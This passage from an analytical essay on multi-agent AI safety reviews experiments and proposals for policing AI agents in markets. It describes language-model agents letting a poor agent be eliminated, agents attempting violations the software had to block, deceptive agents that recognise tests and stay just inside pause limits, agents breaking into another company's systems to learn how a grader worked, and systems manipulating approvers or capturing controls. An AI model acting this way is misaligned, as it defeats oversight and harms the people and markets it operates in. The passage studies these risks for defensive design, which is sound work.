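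Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, had already run an experiment of this kind. Three agents each had some resources and had to contribute enough to a common fund to reach a target. If they fell short, a rule determined who was eliminated from the game. Chen compared five rules while keeping everything else the same: remove the poorest agent, remove the richest, remove one at random, let the agents vote, or wait until the last round and then remove everyone. The study covered seven language models and 33,924 games.

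Suppose the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents have 11 between them, so they can reach the target without the poorest. But under the rule that removes the poorest agent, they can also contribute nothing in the first round and let that agent be removed. Several of the models did this.

Changing only the rule shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. The safest rule was to wait until the end for six of the models, but to remove the richest for Gemini 3 Pro. A rule that the market has tested on one model may therefore not suit the next.

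The wording of a rule mattered too. When GPT-5.1 agents played a single round under a rule that named the poorest agent as the target for elimination, a poorest agent was eliminated in 81% of games. When Chen deleted the sentence that named the target and left the payoffs unchanged, the figure fell to 22%. It was 65% in three-round games, where the agents could see who was eliminated and infer the rule. These results show that researchers can measure the effect of a single rule, but they don't predict what would happen in a real market, because the game is very simple and the agents don't communicate.

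Tests should count attempted violations as well as successful ones. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (X, 2026) found no violations under either of two arrangements. The agents in one never attempted any, but in the other the software had to block attempts in 51 of 384 runs, so those agents are safe only as long as the software works.

### Can one agent fool every layer?

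Combining the two views should make a market safer, because a bad agent has to get past both its developer's tests and the market's checks. Tomašev and colleagues expect their layers of safeguards to be robust enough together if their failures are "largely uncorrelated". But a capable, deceptive agent could pass every check for the same reason. If it can tell when someone is watching, it will give good answers in its developer's tests, trade honestly during inspections and keep its prices just inside the limit that triggers a pause.

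Suppose each of four layers misses a bad agent 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, one bad agent in 10,000 gets through. Now suppose that 2% of bad agents are deceptive enough to fool every layer. The share that gets through is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 2.01%

This is about 200 times as high. A fifth layer of the same quality would lower it only to 2.00%, because adding layers helps only against the agents that the layers can catch.

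Even in experiments with matched populations, all the rules will look equally good if every agent behaves well because it recognises a test.

Normative competence doesn't answer the objection and could make matters worse, since an agent that predicts punishment well can also predict when it will go unpunished. Normative compliance would answer the objection, but someone would have to verify that the agent has it. Researchers can calculate sanction regret, which counts unpunished violations, in a simulation where they see everything, but in a real market nobody sees the violations that matter most.

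Value-aware agents raise the same difficulty. Montes and colleagues assume that the agent really has the values its designer gave it, which is the point in dispute. Edelman and colleagues recognise the problem but leave it open, asking how negotiators could guard against agents that falsely claim to be committed to a principle.

Törnberg's principle of independent judgement partly addresses the objection, because inspectors that run on different models are less likely to share a flaw. But an agent that is better at deception than all of them could still deceive each one.

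Tomašev and colleagues have the best answer, because some of their measures don't depend on the agent's honesty. They would keep the triggers for an investigation secret and change them over time, as financial auditors do, so that an agent can't stay just inside a known limit. A market can do this and still give agents the readable standards that Hadfield's approach requires if it publishes its rules but hides how it checks them, much as tax law is public but the choice of whom to audit is not. However, secrecy can also give agents a reason to seek out what is hidden. In July, OpenAI's agents helped to break into another company's systems because they wanted to know how a grader worked.

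They would also study the internal workings of models, which might reveal a deceptive plan that doesn't show in their behaviour. They accept that these techniques can't yet replace tests of behaviour. Their other measures limit what an agent can do, regardless of its intentions. The market would be separate from the open internet, agents would have access only to the tools their roles require, and no agent or group would be allowed to accumulate too much computing power.

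These limits would protect people from the 2% of bad agents that no inspection catches, but only while the limits hold. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve its actions, and that anyone who captured the central controls could switch off the safeguards or turn them against others. The limits also make agents less useful. An agent in a sealed market can't buy a real box of hake, and any connection that lets it do so also gives it a way to affect the outside world.
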